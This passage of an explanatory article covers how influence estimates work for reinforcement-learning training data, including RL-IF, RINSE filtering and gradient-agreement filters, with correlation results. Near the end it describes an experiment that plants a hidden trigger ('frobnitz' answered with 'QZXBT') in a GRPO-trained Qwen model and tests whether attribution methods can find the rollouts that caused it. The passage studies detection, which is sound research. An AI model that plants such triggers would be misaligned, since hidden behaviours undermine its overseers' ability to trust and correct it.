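The matrix $A$ describes how the difference carries through an update on the same data. $B$ describes the effect of collecting the round's data with a slightly different policy. Liu and colleagues call these the optimization and sampling effects. The version of their estimator that needs less compute drops $B$, so it estimates replay.

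The tests of the method address different counterfactuals. With all later rollouts fixed, the method's estimates correlated well with actual retraining for up to five rounds, while a method like the one-round score worked well for only one. This validates the method for replay.

Liu and colleagues tested removals on two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, with the policy collecting fresh rollouts after each removal. Removing one record has too small an effect to measure reliably, so they removed 100 random subsets of 4,096 records and retrained 32 times for each. On FrozenLake, they removed individual samples, with 256 retraining runs. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured effects.

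| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-round gradient score (TracIn) | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| RL-IF without the sampling effect | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| RL-IF with the sampling effect | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.69 |

The first two columns are rank correlations and the last is an ordinary correlation. On the robots, including the sampling effect made almost no difference, but neither version predicted much. On FrozenLake, where the learning rate was 50 times higher, including it seemed to help, although the standard errors of the two lower values are about 0.16. All these tests covered only two rounds.

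The near-tie on the robots is weak evidence that changes in later data don't matter. Liu and colleagues compute the sampling term $B$ from the probability of each action in its state, without accounting for how often the policy reaches that state. Single-token importance ratios also leave this out. If a sample's main effect was to lead the policy into new situations, $B$ computed this way would leave out most of that effect. Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on the sampling effect, but it assumes that the learning rate falls steadily after the sample. They leave open when the effect becomes dominant.

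Even the version that needs less computation is useful for choosing training data. RINSE, a filtering method, trains for up to five rounds, scores all the records, removes the worst (usually 10%), and trains again from the starting point on the rest. Averaged over six environments, it needed 42.8% fewer rollouts than standard PPO to reach the same performance. On Ant, its best average return was 1,643, compared with 862 for the one-round filter and 734 for standard training. The extra work added 62% to 128% to the time per round, but on the toxicity task RINSE still reached the target more than three times as fast as standard training.

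RINSE removes some of the stored rollouts and retrains on the rest, so replay is the right counterfactual for deciding which ones to remove. Its gains therefore don't validate the method as an estimate of what would happen if the rollouts were collected again.

### Is local influence enough?

For the same reason, local methods are defensible for filtering a batch. The developer already has the data and needs to know only which samples to use in the next few updates. Tracing the samples' effects through the whole run would take a lot of compute and might not improve the choice. In the RINSE experiments, looking further ahead helped only up to about five rounds.

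Other filters use even less information. *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) drops samples whose gradients point against the average gradient of their mini-batch, and reports consistent improvements with PPO, GRPO and DPO. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) compares each response's gradient with one from a validation set. Local influence is often enough to find a faulty advantage estimate or a bad batch.

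Local scores can still be misleading about a sample's effect on later rounds. In LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game, Liu and colleagues found samples that looked harmful in the short term but improved the policy in the long run. A filter based on agreement with the batch could also discard rare but important samples. In the gridworld, for example, removing the rare "streak" states slowed the agents' learning considerably. Each agent in that experiment was retrained on its own new episodes, so the experiment measured the effects of collecting new data, but for a group of start states rather than a single episode.

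We need this longer view to explain why a mechanism formed over many rounds, but gradient scores do not yet provide it reliably. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a known cause in a GRPO run on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. After a short supervised warm-up, some rollouts in the first 200 of 1,000 steps earned a bonus for answering the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Nautiyal then tested whether attribution methods could find the rollouts that had earned the bonus.

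A method that searched only recent rollouts could not find the cause in any of three runs, because it lay near the start. Methods that covered the whole run were correct in 38% to 42% of their selections, against about 9% by chance, but ranking steps by gradient size, without reference to the behaviour, scored 39% to 42%. These methods stored one gradient per step, so they could find the steps with large updates but not the responsible rollouts within a step. Scores for individual rollouts were unstable. For one checkpoint, the score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, on a fresh set of responses.

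The rewarded rollouts nevertheless caused the behaviour. Nautiyal retrained without them in an earlier, closely matched set-up where the bonus applied throughout training. The share of test prompts that produced "QZXBT" fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing equally many random rollouts had no effect. Gradients of the trigger tokens alone did point consistently in the direction of the behaviour, so attribution to tokens may eventually work better than attribution to whole responses.

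Until then, the most direct way to measure a long-term effect is to return to a checkpoint saved before the samples were used and train several copies from it, some with the samples and some without, letting each copy collect its own data. The robot tests used 32 repetitions per subset, which suggests that the results will be noisy, so for a language model this is realistic only for sizeable groups of samples and fairly short stretches of training. Testing all the copies on the same probe set would then show which predictions the samples had changed.
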